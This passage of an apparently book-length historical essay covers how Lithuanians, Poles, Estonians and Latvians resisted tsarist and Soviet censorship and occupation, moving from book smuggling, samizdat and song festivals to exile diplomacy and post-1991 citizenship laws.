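Russian officials seized 196,259 copies between 1891 and 1903, or about 15,000 a year. A common estimate is that smugglers brought in 30,000 to 40,000 books a year towards the end of the ban and lost a third of them. But seizures averaged nearly 19,000 a year in 1900–02, so either the trade was larger than estimated or the smugglers lost about half their books.

Merkys also compiled a register of people caught with banned publications. It lists 2,854 people, according to a review of the register, *Informacinė knyga apie draustosios lietuviškos spaudos kelią ir platintojus* (Matulaitytė, 1995). In 45% of the cases the accused had only kept the publications, and the rest were split almost equally between carriers and distributors. Four fifths of those caught were peasants. The police caught few people before the early 1880s, although they could have found a book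 in nearly every literate peasant's home, so the number of arrests depended heavily on how hard they looked. The register leaves out anyone who was never caught, and a later directory names 5,880 supporters and readers.

Punishment depended on a book's content. In November 1894 police found 1,735 publications at the home of Antanas Bružas, who organised transport for the Garšviai society. They fined him less than ten roubles, but when they discovered that 959 of the publications were hostile to the tsar, he got two years in prison and three in exile. The state sent about 157 smugglers to Siberia and imprisoned some 900 other people. Courts could have been harsher, but the ban never had a clear basis in law, and Stražas writes that it disgusted many Russian scholars and liberals.

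In June 1895, police looking for a murderer stopped Ūdra on the road and arrested him after finding letters about smuggling. At his home they found a notebook of his customers' names, addresses and debts, which he kept because he sold on credit. The police used it to break up the society. Bielinis escaped and went on smuggling.

Russia also needed help on the Prussian side of the border. In 1895 a Prussian policeman caught Bielinis's brother with 2,754 publications and handed him to the Russians. The publishers and traders of Tilsit sued the policeman for their lost profits, and he went to prison for nine months.

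### What the ban achieved

In 1898 Russia's education ministry recommended lifting the ban because it had encouraged Lithuanian nationalism. Officials also saw that they could censor a legal press but not one in Prussia. The tsar lifted the ban in 1904, shortly after war broke out with Japan.

Stražas argues that the ban and Russian schooling reduced education. He cites the 1897 census, in which 55% of people aged 10 to 19 in Kaunas province had some education, compared with 66% of those in their twenties. But the figures do not show a steady decline, because many in the younger group were still learning and the share among people in their thirties was 62%, lower than among those in their twenties.

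The books had the least effect in much of Vilnius province, where many priests prayed and preached in Polish. Merkys finds that Lithuanian books spread there mainly in parishes whose priests accepted Lithuanian in worship. About 81% of a sample of 239 national activists came from the eight districts where the trade was busiest. The books may have helped make these people activists, but Stražas points out that in the Suwałki region, which included three of these districts, serfs had also been freed early and more farmers could afford to educate their sons.

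Russia banned Belarusian publications too, and Merkys considers the Belarusians much less able to resist. Lithuanians already had readers, a clergy that increasingly used their language, and printers just across the border.

### The Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania

Soviet publishers printed Lithuanian books legally and in large numbers, so underground writers no longer had to preserve the language and instead recorded what the censors left out. Their texts were samizdat (Russian for "self-published"), uncensored writing that people copied and passed on privately. Typists made several copies at once by layering thin paper with carbon paper and striking the keys hard, though the last copy was often barely legible.

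The *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania* ran to 81 issues between March 1972 and March 1989. Sigitas Tamkevičius, a parish priest, edited it until his arrest in 1983. Priests and parishioners sent him reports of trials, searches, and teachers who humiliated children for going to church. Priests and nuns, who mostly worked unpaid, typed and carried the issues. Each issue carried a request to pass it on. Some copies went to Moscow, where dissidents used the reports in their own *Chronicle of Current Events* and helped get them abroad.

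The KGB, the Soviet secret police, searched homes, followed suspects and compared the type on seized pages with that of typewriters it found. In 1974 it caught Nijolė Sadūnaitė typing the eleventh issue, and a court sentenced her to three years in a labour camp and three in exile. The Moscow biologist Sergei Kovalev, who had helped circulate the *Chronicle*, got seven years in a camp and three in exile. After Tamkevičius was arrested, he was held in camps and exile until 1988, but other clergy took over and the KGB never stopped publication.

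### How many readers have to retype?

Samizdat could spread or die out depending on how many readers retyped it. Suppose each typing makes five copies and each copy has one reader. If one reader in five retypes the text, each round produces five new copies, for a total of 50 after ten rounds. If two in five retype it, the number of new copies doubles each round, and the total after ten rounds is 5,115. If only three in twenty do, each round is a quarter smaller than the last, and the text dies out after about 20 copies.

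The police could therefore stop a text from spreading without finding most of the copies. If two readers in five were willing to retype a text, the police could halt its growth by arresting or frightening half of those willing. Readers could make up for this by lending copies. If ten people read each copy, only one reader in fifty had to retype the text to keep circulation steady.

Real readers varied more than this. A priest with a trusted typist might produce dozens of copies, while many texts probably circulated within one group of friends who had all read them already. Retyping also introduced mistakes, and nobody could withdraw a faulty copy.

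### Polish publishers and their duplicators

Polish dissidents began with typewriters too. After the government crushed protests against price rises in June 1976, intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee to help the victims. Its supporters wanted to reach more people than a typist could. NOWA, the first and largest of the new underground publishers, opened in 1977. One of its leaders was Mirosław Chojecki, a chemist once expelled from the Warsaw Polytechnic for joining a student strike.

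NOWA used duplicators. A typist cut letters into a waxed stencil, and the machine pressed ink through the cuts onto paper. One typing could yield hundreds or thousands of copies. Making 3,000 copies by typewriter, five at a time, would take 600 typings, or 6,000 hours if each typing took ten hours.

Sympathisers smuggled some machines in from the West. Printers also built simple screen-printing frames and made ink with washing paste. They bought paper in small amounts, took it from state offices, or paid state employees to get it. A crew might stay in a borrowed house for days while printing, because neighbours would notice people coming and going. Couriers then took the books to distributors, who sold them to people they knew.

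NOWA charged for its books and paid its authors and printers, so sales of one title helped pay for the next. It published banned Polish writers and translations of foreign ones, including George Orwell and Günter Grass, often in editions of several thousand. Émigré publishing houses supplied many of the texts. Another underground group revived the name of *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), a socialist newspaper that had a print run of just over 1,000 copies an issue in the 1890s. The new *Robotnik* had a print run of about 20,000 by 1980.

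The police could detain people for 48 hours without charge, and did so repeatedly. They also confiscated books and machines. In 1980 they arrested Chojecki over a state-owned duplicator. He went on hunger strike, and a court gave him a suspended sentence. Under martial law from December 1981, the authorities interned thousands of people, but underground publishers were working again within months. By the usual estimates, they produced more than 6,000 books and pamphlets and several thousand periodicals between 1976 and 1989. Sales paid for part of this, and Western governments, trade unions and émigrés sent money and equipment.

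The authorities could find a duplicator more easily than a typewriter because it was noisy and used a lot of paper. Polish publishers could accept that risk because they were usually not sent to a camp for years when they lost a machine, whereas people in Soviet Lithuania could be for typing a few copies.

### Reading the texts back by radio

A single copy of a banned text that reached the West could return by radio. Travellers, diplomats and journalists carried samizdat out of the Soviet Union, sometimes on microfilm. Vatican Radio and the American-funded Radio Liberty then read from it in Lithuanian, and Radio Free Europe did the same for Polish texts. Some programmes were read slowly enough for listeners to write down the words and make new copies.

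The stations' researchers estimated that about a quarter of Soviet adults listened to some Western station in a typical week during the 1980s. They interviewed Soviet citizens travelling abroad, who were not typical of the population, and adjusted for age, education and other differences. Many listeners also tuned in for news or music, but even a small part of the audience would have been millions of people.

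The authorities jammed programmes by broadcasting noise on the same frequency, so that a radio picked up both. Local jammers could drown out a station across a city, but their signal weakened quickly with distance, so people could often hear more in the countryside. More powerful jammers far away bounced their noise off the upper atmosphere, as the foreign stations did with their programmes. For an hour or two in the evening, this noise often failed to get through, while programmes from the west still could. This happened because many of these jammers were east of their targets, where night fell earlier and changed how the atmosphere reflected radio waves.

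The stations also broadcast on several frequencies at once, and each frequency needed its own jammer. The Soviet Union jammed the BBC and Voice of America on and off until 1987, and Radio Liberty until 1988.

### What censors could control

Censors were most effective where a text had to pass through a place they controlled. They could stop a book at a legal printing house before anyone read it, and many authors left out whatever they expected the censor to remove. States also kept photocopiers in locked rooms. Once a text was circulating privately, the police had to find the copies one by one, usually through informers. They could open some letters, but nobody could read them all. (Automated censorship may change this, as a later section explains.)

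Romania tried to control typewriters. A 1983 decree required owners to register their machines and give the police a sample of the type, and it let the police refuse permission to anyone they considered dangerous. Each typewriter has small defects, such as a chipped or crooked letter, so the police could match a leaflet to a machine. Romania produced very little samizdat. The secret police, who isolated the few open dissidents, may have been a bigger reason for this than the decree.

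### The sceptics' case

Most Soviet citizens never held a samizdat text. Even the best-known periodicals probably circulated in no more than a few thousand typed copies per issue, in a country of about 250 million. Sceptics argue that falling living standards, debt and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions did far more to end communist rule than samizdat did. From 1987 Gorbachev also let legal magazines publish banned works, and the largest of them soon reached more readers than samizdat ever had. In Lithuania, the founders of Sąjūdis, the movement that led the country to independence, were not the *Chronicle*'s priests but writers and scholars with officially permitted careers, some of them Communist Party members.

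Romania's case supports the sceptics. Its economy was in severe trouble in the 1980s, and the regime fell in 1989 with almost no underground press. But former communists won the first free election there, while in Poland the communists lost to an opposition that had been publishing for thirteen years.

Poland had waves of protest over prices in 1970, 1976 and 1980, but only the last produced a lasting national organisation. Several leaders of the 1980 strike in Gdańsk had written for or distributed underground papers, and the strikers demanded limits on censorship as well as higher pay. Underground publishing accounts for only part of the difference, because the papal visit of 1979 had also made people bolder.

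The sceptics are probably right about why the regimes fell, but their case is weaker on what people could do afterwards. The older Lithuanian example shows this best. Under the tsars, Lithuanian had competing dialects and no agreed spelling. Writers for the banned newspapers largely settled on a standard, borrowing the letters *č* and *š* from Czech, and Jonas Jablonskis set out its grammar in 1901. When Lithuania became independent in 1918, it had a written language that its schools, courts and ministries could use.

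## Song festivals and public memory in the Soviet Baltic states

Every few years, the Soviet state brought tens of thousands of Estonians and Latvians together to sing. These festivals gave them a better way to find out what others thought than samizdat gave readers in Soviet Lithuania, who could not tell how many other people had read the same pages.

### Festivals under the tsars

Estonians and Latvians took the idea of choral festivals from the Baltic Germans. The publisher Johann Voldemar Jannsen organised the first Estonian festival in Tartu in 1869. It officially marked fifty years since serfdom ended in the province, which made it easier for the Russian authorities to approve. According to Laulupidu's *History, facts and figures of the Estonian Song Celebration*, 878 men sang or played in brass bands, and all the songs were in Estonian. Jannsen's daughter, the poet Lydia Koidula, wrote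 the words to "Mu isamaa on minu arm" ("My fatherland is my love"). Latvians held their first national festival in Riga in 1873, with about 1,000 singers. Lithuanians had no national festival until 1924.

The tsar's officials later pushed for more Russian in public life, but in 1891 more than half of the festival's songs were still in Estonian. The singers also spontaneously sang "Mu isamaa, mu õnn ja rõõm" ("My fatherland, my happiness and joy"), which became independent Estonia's anthem. The Soviet authorities banned it, but people in Tallinn could still hear the tune on Finnish radio because Finland's anthem uses it too.

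### What the Soviet state wanted from the choirs

Large choirs made good propaganda, and the Soviet authorities demanded that Estonia's first post-war song festival, in 1947, have at least as many performers as before the war. The organisers reached 25,760 by bringing in more than 6,000 women and a similar number of children, according to a festival history by Tartu Laulupidu. Estimates of the audience ranged from 10,000 to an implausible 275,000. Choirs got free scores, food and fabric for costumes, and most of the songs were Estonian, according to a 2016 presentation on Musiikkikirjastot.fi, a Finnish music library site.

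The next festival, in 1950, was much harsher. That year the authorities arrested three of the five chief conductors of 1947. Choirs of miners and Soviet soldiers joined the programme, and every type of choir had to sing one song in Russian, Tartu Laulupidu reports. Singers later said they had performed propaganda at the Soviet festivals so that they could go on singing Estonian songs.

Soviet ideology allowed each nation its own culture and encouraged everyone to love the homeland. In *The Estonian Festival of Song and Dance*, von Geldern points out that a choir could praise the homeland in official language while the audience took it to mean Estonia. He says the entire audience understood it this way. No one can know that, but the wording made that interpretation easy. Koidula's poem praises Estonia without mentioning a state or a ruler. One line complains of slander by envious foreigners,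 and listeners could decide who they were.

### "Mu isamaa on minu arm"

The composer Gustav Ernesaks set Koidula's poem "Mu isamaa" to new music in 1944, while he was in Russia. He also wrote the anthem of Soviet Estonia and a song about Stalin, so the authorities had no obvious reason to suspect him. Choirs first performed his version at the 1947 festival, but the authorities kept it off the programme in the 1950s.

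In 1960, the choirs, with about 30,000 performers, started singing the banned song without permission. Ernesaks hesitated, then climbed onto the conductor's stand and led them. Tartu Laulupidu writes that it was the official closing song from then on, while ERR News' *Unity and strength* says that the ban lasted until 1965. In both accounts, the singers got the song back into the programme by singing it together, when officials could hardly arrest them all.

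The centenary festival of 27–29 June 1969 had 30,230 performers, and common estimates put the audience above 100,000. "Mu isamaa" was legal by then, but the choirs and audience insisted on singing it repeatedly. Officials ordered the singers off the stage and tried to drown them out, according to ERR News. In 1980 many choirs again refused to leave the stage and kept singing, according to Tartu Laulupidu.

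Latvians had a similar song in "Gaismas pils" ("The Castle of Light"), about a sunken castle that rises when someone speaks its forgotten name. Officials left it out of the 1985 festival program, but the singers called the elderly conductor Haralds Mednis to the podium and performed it anyway.

### A shrinking share of the population

The choirs stayed about the same size while Estonians became a smaller share of Estonia's population. In June 1941 the Soviet authorities deported about 10,000 people from Estonia, 15,000 from Latvia and 17,000 from Lithuania. More than 70,000 Estonians fled west in 1944, and the Soviet authorities carried out another mass deportation in March 1949. New factories and military bases then brought in people from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus.

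In *The Baltic States* (1989), Misiunas and Taagepera compiled the table's figures on immigration and language. The first and third rows come from national censuses.

| | Estonia | Latvia | Lithuania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main nationality's share of population between the wars | 88% | About 75% | 84%, within different borders |
| Share in 1979 | 64.7% | 53.7% | 80.0% |
| Share in 1989 | 61.5% | 52.0% | 79.6% |
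| Immigrants, 1965–84 | 140,000 | 226,000 | 159,000 |
| Russians fluent in the republic's language, 1979 | 13.0% | 20.1% | 37.4% |

If population shares had kept changing at the 1979–1989 rate, Latvians would have become a minority in Latvia around 2001, and Estonians in Estonia around 2025. Lithuania was less exposed to this shift because it was less urban and had a higher birth rate, according to The Northern Voices' *The hidden Soviet policy that changed two Baltics, not three*. Misiunas and Taagepera feared that the Lithuanian share had also begun to fall quickly, and estimated it at 78.7% for 1985, but the 1989 census did not confirm this.

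Few newcomers had much chance to learn the local language. Until 1982 Estonia trained no teachers specifically to teach Estonian in its Russian-language schools, and after that it trained ten a year. But more than half of the children of Baltic–Russian couples who stayed in the region chose the Baltic nationality.

Immigration also gave people a grievance they could raise without mentioning independence. In 1987 Estonians protested against a plan for huge phosphorite mines. The mines would have needed thousands of workers from elsewhere in the Soviet Union, but they also threatened the groundwater, which people could safely complain about. The government dropped the plan.

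### Anniversaries in the street

Families of people deported on 14 June 1941 had privately marked the date for decades. On 14 June 1987, a small dissident group called Helsinki-86 laid flowers at the Freedom Monument in Riga, and several thousand people came. On 23 August that year, the anniversary of the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact, crowds met in all three Baltic capitals, including perhaps 2,000 people in a Tallinn park and several hundred at the statue of Adam Mickiewicz in Vilnius.

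They wanted Moscow to publish the pact's secret protocols, in which Germany and the Soviet Union had divided up the region. The Soviet government denied that they existed. Its textbooks taught that Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians had risen against their own governments in 1940 and then asked to join the Soviet Union. If the protocols were real, the three countries had come under Soviet rule through a deal with Hitler, and Moscow would have to explain why that rule should continue.

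In 1979, on the pact's fortieth anniversary, 45 Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians had signed an appeal with the same demand. A court later sentenced one of them, the Estonian Mart Niklus, to ten years in a camp and five in exile. Within weeks of the Tallinn meeting in 1987, the authorities expelled one of its organisers, Tiit Madisson, to Sweden. He had to leave his country, but anyone deciding whether to come to the next meeting could see that the punishment had become lighter.

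People with official careers then began to repeat what the dissidents had said. In June 1988 the journalist Mavriks Vulfsons, a veteran communist, told a meeting of Latvian writers that there had been no revolution in 1940, only an occupation. By August, newspapers in the region were printing the protocols.

### The summer of 1988

In May 1988 a pop festival in Tartu featured five patriotic songs by the composer Alo Mattiisen. The next month, thousands of people began gathering night after night at Tallinn's Song Festival Grounds to sing through the night. Many carried the blue, black and white flag of the old Estonian republic, which had been illegal for decades. The crowd knew the songs and the place, although nobody had scheduled a festival or submitted a programme to the censors.

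On 11 September a crowd filled the same grounds for "Song of Estonia". The usual figure is 300,000, though *Without a song or a dance what are we?* gives 250,000. Even the lower figure equals about a quarter of the Estonians in Estonia. The Musiikkikirjastot.fi presentation notes that speakers demanded the restoration of independence, for the first time at the festival grounds.

### The Baltic Way

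On 23 August 1989, fifty years after the Molotov–Ribbentrop Pact, people joined hands for about 15 minutes in a line from Tallinn through Riga to Vilnius. The Estonian and Latvian popular fronts and Lithuania's Sąjūdis assigned towns to stretches of road, arranged buses and announced by radio when to link hands.

Most accounts say the human chain was 675 kilometres long and had about two million participants, though Laulupidu rounds the length to 600. That would be about three people per metre, when one would have been enough. Either the line was several people deep in many places, as photographs of the towns suggest, or the organisers' estimate is too high. Even one million people would have been an eighth of the population of the three republics.

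Three days later the Communist Party's leaders in Moscow warned that the fate of the Baltic peoples was in serious danger. But on 24 December the Soviet parliament condemned the secret protocols and declared them void from the moment they were signed. Niklus had been sent to a camp partly for demanding this ten years earlier.

### Why it happened so fast

In 1979 only 45 people were willing to sign. Probably few of the people in the chain had changed their minds about Soviet rule in the ten years since. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) offers an explanation based on preference falsification, Kuran's term for hiding one's real political views in public.

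In his model, everyone has a private preference, x, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot. It runs from 0 for firm support of the government to 1 for firm support of the opposition. In public they pick a side. Each side can reward its supporters or make life unpleasant for others, and larger sides do so more effectively. People also dislike lying about what they think, especially when the lie is big.

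In a simplified version, let S be the share of people whom everyone expects to back the opposition, and let a be the strength of the government's rewards and punishments, with the opposition's set at 1. Backing the government is worth a(1 − S) + (1 − x), and backing the opposition is worth S + x. A person therefore backs the opposition if

x > (1 + a)(1 − S)/2

Suppose that 30% of people have a private preference of 0.9, 40% have 0.6 and 30% have 0.3. The table shows how many end up backing the opposition after seeing what others do and adjusting.

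| Strength of the government's rewards and punishments (a) | If people at first expect nobody to oppose | If people at first expect 40% to oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 100% |

Private opinions are the same in all three rows. At 0.7, the most discontented 30% speak out even if they expect to be alone. Once others see them, the next 40% join, and then everyone else does. At 0.9, nobody wants to go first, but people will act if they believe 40% are with them. At 2.5, the same belief changes nothing because the consequences of speaking out are still too severe.

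A song festival could show people how many others shared their views, since a singer in 1969 could hear how many others wanted to sing "Mu isamaa" again. But it could do little to reduce the risk of arrest. Estonians learned a good deal about one another in 1960 and 1969, yet no mass movement followed for almost twenty years. When Mikhail Gorbachev released political prisoners and let demonstrators go home, the risk fell, and each meeting that ended without mass arrests encouraged more people to come to the next. In the famine districts of Ukraine, protest also grew as arrests became rarer.

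Kuran's own cases are France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1978–79, where governments fell with less warning than in the Baltic. But experts on the Baltic were uncertain too, and in 1987 Misiunas and Taagepera still asked whether the Soviet population would go on submitting indefinitely.

The model also shows how a crowd can overstate private support. In the last row of the table, even the 30% who privately lean towards the government join the opposition's crowd. Secret ballots measure support better. In early 1991, about 78% of voters in Estonia, 74% in Latvia and more than 90% in Lithuania backed independence. Latvians were barely half of Latvia's population, so many Russians and others must have voted for independence too.

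### Singing and Gorbachev

*When songs trumped rifles* (2014), a University of Washington article about a book by the folklorist Guntis Šmidchens, makes a strong claim for the power of singing. According to the article, Gorbachev faced the prospect of killing thousands of unarmed people and chose to let the Baltic countries go.

Gorbachev tried to stop the Baltic states from leaving the Soviet Union. He cut Lithuania's fuel supplies in 1990 after it declared independence. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius, and a week later Soviet forces killed several more in Riga. A photograph in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Singing Revolution* (2016) shows Lithuanians singing on 11 January as soldiers prepared to take the Vilnius press building, which they then captured. Moscow recognised Baltic independence only in September 1991, after a failed coup had destroyed most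 of Gorbachev's power. *Vägivallatus armastab vabadust* ("Nonviolence loves freedom"), a largely admiring review of Šmidchens's book, says that politics and a favourable moment also mattered.

Lithuania was the first to declare independence, although its festivals were the youngest. All fifteen Soviet republics were independent by the end of 1991, including several in Central Asia that had no comparable mass movement. According to the official results of a Soviet referendum that March, more than 90% of voters in each Central Asian republic backed keeping the union. The counts may have been dishonest, but few people there were demonstrating for independence. A republic therefore did not need singing to become independent once the Soviet Union was collapsing.

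Gorbachev had hoped that more open debate would strengthen the Soviet Union, and his reforms do not explain why so many Balts used their new freedom to demand independence. In Estonia and Latvia, the festivals had given people songs they all knew, local choirs that met every week, and long practice in gathering peacefully. Scharlin-Pettee (2017), in *A Nation in Concert*, argues that the festivals also gave Estonians the confidence and safety to ask for independence. The claim about confidence is plausible, but the safety came mostly from Moscow and could have ended at any time before August 1991.

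## Exile institutions and the legal claim to statehood

A people under occupation can keep songs, prayers and hidden books, but it needs members abroad to run free newspapers and schools and to represent its lost state to other governments. Crowds in Tallinn could demand independence in 1988 because Moscow had stopped arresting them, while Estonians in New York had been free to do so since 1940. The American government also continued to treat the Estonian consulate in New York as the office of an existing state.

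### Polish exiles in Paris

After Russia crushed the uprising of 1830–31, members of Poland's insurgent government and parliament fled west with thousands of soldiers. According to Kalembka's *"Great" Polish political Emigration* (2004), about 6,000 exiles had reached France by 1837. By 1870 they and later arrivals had founded more than 100 societies and about 150 journals, most of them short-lived.

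Prince Adam Czartoryski, a former foreign minister to the tsar, led a group named after his Paris mansion, the Hôtel Lambert. He thought that only a war between the great powers could restore Poland, and he lobbied for it in Paris and London although no Polish state existed. Polish History's *The Great Emigration* calls this "diplomacy without credentials". During the Crimean War his followers helped raise Cossack units under Polish officers for the Ottoman sultan, but the peace congress of 1856 did little for Poland.

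The rival Polish Democratic Society wanted Poles to free themselves, and promised to emancipate the peasants to win their support. In February 1846 it inspired an attempted national uprising. Instead of joining, peasants in western Galicia killed about 1,000 nobles and estate officials, including many of the would-be rebels. The exiles had spent ten years planning for the peasants without learning how much they distrusted anyone from a manor house.

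The exiles' writing outlasted their plans. Adam Mickiewicz published *Pan Tadeusz* in Paris in 1834, and smuggled copies reached readers at home. From 1840 he lectured on Slavic literature at the Collège de France, a post no Polish patriot could have held in Warsaw. He then joined a mystical sect and preached its ideas in his lectures, which the French government suspended in 1844.

*Les sources historiques du quotidien en exil* (2016) notes that most of the exiles were under 30 and few were married. Many expected to go home soon. When they began to raise families in France, they founded a Polish school, which moved to the Batignolles district in 1844. According to ORPEG, a Polish state body for schools abroad, pupils followed the French curriculum, with extra lessons in Polish language and history. Their uniform copied the one Warsaw's National Guard wore in the rising.

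The school also helped its pupils integrate into French society. In *Francuskie "grandes écoles" i batigniolczycy* ("The French grandes écoles and the Batignolles pupils"), Pugacewicz (2019) follows former pupils through France's elite colleges into engineering and science. An engineer with a French career and a French wife had little reason to move to Warsaw, and his children were likely to grow up French.

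The exiles' quarrels extended to their libraries. *La Bibliothèque polonaise des Batignolles et ses fonds slaves* (Marut, 2026) describes how the school's library became the main rival to the Polish Library that Czartoryski directed. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 ended most of the exiles' political organisations, and many people left for Austrian Galicia, where conditions were freer.

### *Kultura* and the lost eastern cities

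Another wave of exiles formed after the Second World War, when about 600,000 Poles were in the West. One of them, Jerzy Giedroyc, published the journal *Kultura* from 1947 until his death in 2000, mostly from a house outside Paris that he shared with a few colleagues. He printed writers whom the communists had banned, including Czesław Miłosz, who later won the Nobel Prize. The journal sold only a few thousand copies an issue, some of which travellers carried into Poland in their luggage.

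Giedroyc was also willing to anger his readers. The Soviet Union had taken Vilnius and Lwów from Poland, and most exiles wanted both cities back. In 1952 *Kultura* printed a letter urging Poles to give them up, which infuriated many readers. The journal's main political writer, Juliusz Mieroszewski, later argued that Poland would be safer with independent Ukrainian, Lithuanian and Belarusian neighbours than with a claim to their land. Censors in Poland blocked open debate about the eastern border, and the exile government in London refused to accept that border.

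After 1989 Poland's elected governments did what *Kultura* had recommended, and in December 1991 Poland was the first country to recognise independent Ukraine. They had other reasons too, since reopening Poland's eastern border might have encouraged Germans to question its western one. But Polish leaders had been reading *Kultura*'s argument for years, so they did not have to invent the policy in a crisis.

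### Irish-American money

Irish emigrants could contribute on a much larger scale. By 1890 about two in five living Irish-born people had emigrated, most of them to the United States. In 1858 Irish exiles founded the Fenian Brotherhood in New York, alongside a secret society in Dublin that later planned the Easter Rising. The American Clan na Gael helped pay for the rising, and the 1916 proclamation acknowledges support from Ireland's "exiled children in America".

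In 1919 Éamon de Valera, the head of the self-declared Irish government, began an eighteen-month tour of the United States. He sold more than $5 million of bond certificates, which the republic promised to honour once it had international recognition. He also fell out with the Irish-American leaders John Devoy and Daniel Cohalan. They had spent much of an earlier fund on a campaign to keep America out of the League of Nations, a cause that mattered more to them as Americans than to people in Ireland.

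When the treaty of 1921 split the Irish movement, both sides claimed the roughly $2.5 million still in New York banks. In 1927 a New York court ordered the banks to return the money to the subscribers. De Valera then asked the subscribers to sign their rights over to him, and used the proceeds to start a newspaper.

Organisations that recruited openly were also easy to infiltrate. Thomas Beach, an Englishman who called himself Henri Le Caron, spied on the Fenians and Clan na Gael for Britain for more than twenty years. The Fenians trusted him to store weapons for their 1870 raid on Canada, which failed because the Canadians were waiting for them.

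Irish-Americans never secured recognition of the republic from the United States, which was Britain's ally and did not regard Ireland as an occupied state. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could make a stronger legal case because they were recognised members of the League of Nations when they lost their independence.

### Why the Baltic states still existed in law

On 23 July 1940 Sumner Welles, the acting US secretary of state, condemned the "devious processes" by which a powerful neighbour was destroying the three Baltic republics. *80th Anniversary of the Welles Declaration* (Shimkus, 2020) gives the full text, which does not mention recognition. However, the United States had refused since 1932 to recognise territory taken by force, and it applied that policy to the Baltic states until 1991. President Roosevelt had frozen their assets in America eight days before the declaration, before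 Moscow could claim them.

This policy rested on legal continuity, the doctrine that a state still exists in law while another power illegally occupies it. The state keeps its treaties, property and citizens even if it has no working government, but somebody still has to sign its documents. On 17 May 1940, a month before Soviet troops occupied the country, Latvia's government gave its envoy in London, Kārlis Zariņš, emergency powers to represent it if war cut off contact. *Latvian Exile Government Proposals* (Deksnis, 2016) reports that Lithuania's diplomats had similar authority, while Estonia's apparently never received it formally.

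The diplomats could issue and renew passports. Not every country accepted these passports, but they gave refugees an alternative to Soviet papers or statelessness. Baltic activists also pointed to the open legations when they lobbied Western governments.

Zariņš opposed forming a Latvian exile government because the British Foreign Office had told him that it would not recognise one, and he feared losing his own status. Estonians formed an exile government in Oslo in 1953, but no country recognised it, and neither did Estonia's own diplomats. Lithuania's main exile committee feuded with Lithuanian diplomats in front of the West German foreign ministry. Until the late 1980s, many Latvian exiles wrongly believed that their envoys could make other countries put pressure on Moscow.

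### Gold and ageing diplomats

By 1979 the three Baltic legations in the United States were running out of money. They depended on frozen Baltic assets, which the Treasury released a little at a time. In *Baltic Tale*, Longo describes trying to solve the problem as the State Department official responsible for Baltic affairs. Direct American funding would have supported Moscow's claim that the legations were American puppets, and Congress could have cut the funding in any year.

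Longo found that Latvia still had gold at the Federal Reserve Bank. The official price had been $35 an ounce until 1971, but by 1979 the market price was several hundred dollars. An ounce sold at $350 would pay for ten times as many dollars of rent and salaries as one sold at $35. Longo proposed selling some gold each year and investing the proceeds, so that the interest could support all three legations. He spent a year persuading the Latvian chargé d'affaires, Anatol Dinbergs, and then had to persuade the Estonian and Lithuanian representatives, who were not used to working with Latvia.

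The diplomats were also growing old, and there was no government to appoint new ones. The State Department decided that each could nominate a successor from his own emigrant community, subject to tacit American approval. Some of the original diplomats stayed on anyway. Ernst Jaakson, who was at Estonia's consulate in New York in 1940, became the restored republic's ambassador in 1991, aged 86.

Britain was less consistent. It recognised Soviet control of the Baltic states in fact but not in law, and in 1942 it moved their envoys from its main diplomatic list to an appendix. In the late 1960s it used Baltic gold held in London to compensate British people with claims against the Soviet Union. Estonian World's *Keeping the flag flying* points out that August Torma, Estonia's envoy in London, had no government to take orders from.

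### States that accepted the annexation

Sweden recognised the annexation early and gave the Soviet Union the Baltic gold it held. Australia recognised it in 1974, but a new government reversed the decision the following year. *Statement by U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on 70th anniversary* of the declaration (2010) says that more than 50 countries followed the American policy. Such counts are uncertain because a government could say nothing. In 1990, officials in Poland and Czechoslovakia claimed that their countries had never recognised the annexation but added that Moscow had never asked them to, according to eesti.ca's *Estonian diplomacy before 1991, a boost for restoration of independence (III)*.

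Western support had weakened by the 1980s. In the 1988 Los Angeles Times article *Annexed Baltic States*, the Lithuanian envoy Stasys Lozoraitis said that many Western European countries "consider us a pain in the neck" because they wanted better relations with Gorbachev.

American non-recognition of the Soviet annexation affected how the Baltic states left the Soviet Union. In April 1990 Moscow passed a law that required a republic to win a two-thirds vote and wait up to five years before it could secede. Baltic leaders replied that countries which had never lawfully joined did not need to secede. In 1991 many Western governments restored diplomatic relations with the Baltic states instead of recognising them as new states. Deksnis credits non-recognition with ultimately forcing Moscow to free them, but that is too strong, since the other Soviet republics became independent in the same year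 without it.

The legal claim was also worth money. Britain and Sweden compensated for the gold they had given away, and in June 1992 Estonia used recovered gold to help back its new currency.

### Who was a citizen in 1992?

The claim that Estonia had never ceased to exist implied that its citizenship had continued too. Its parliament therefore decided in 1992 that people who had been citizens in June 1940 were still citizens, and so were their descendants. Anyone who had settled there under Soviet rule counted as an immigrant. This meant that a woman born in Toronto to Estonian refugees was a citizen even if she had never seen Estonia, but a woman born in Tallinn in 1960 to Russian factory workers was not.

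She could apply for citizenship, but she needed two years' residence, counted from March 1990, and then had to wait another year. She also had to pass a language test, although few Russians in Estonia had ever had proper Estonian lessons. Nobody could complete this process before the parliamentary election of September 1992, and every member elected was an ethnic Estonian. Some of those excluded had voted for independence the year before.

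Latvia restored its pre-war citizenship in October 1991 and did not begin naturalising other residents until 1995. The percentages below are approximate.

| Country | Automatic citizens | Other Soviet-era residents | Residents without citizenship of any country, early to mid-1990s | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Citizens of 1940 and their descendants | Had to naturalise | 32% | 4% |
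| Latvia | Citizens of 1940 and their descendants | Had to naturalise | 29% | 9% |
| Lithuania | Citizens of 1940 and their descendants | Could choose citizenship from 1989 | Very few | Very few |

These residents could live and work in Estonia and Latvia but could not vote in national elections or hold some public jobs. Their numbers fell partly because people naturalised, but also because many others died, emigrated or took Russian citizenship.

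Supporters of the policy argue that an occupying power has no right to change who decides a country's future by moving its own people in. Latvians, who were barely a majority in Latvia, had reason to fear losing control of the state they had just regained. But most settlers had broken no law that they knew of, and their children had not chosen where to be born. Lithuania claimed the same legal continuity and still offered citizenship to nearly all its residents, so the doctrine did not require Estonia and Latvia to exclude anyone. Lithuanians had a much larger majority in their own country, however, so they could be generous at less risk.

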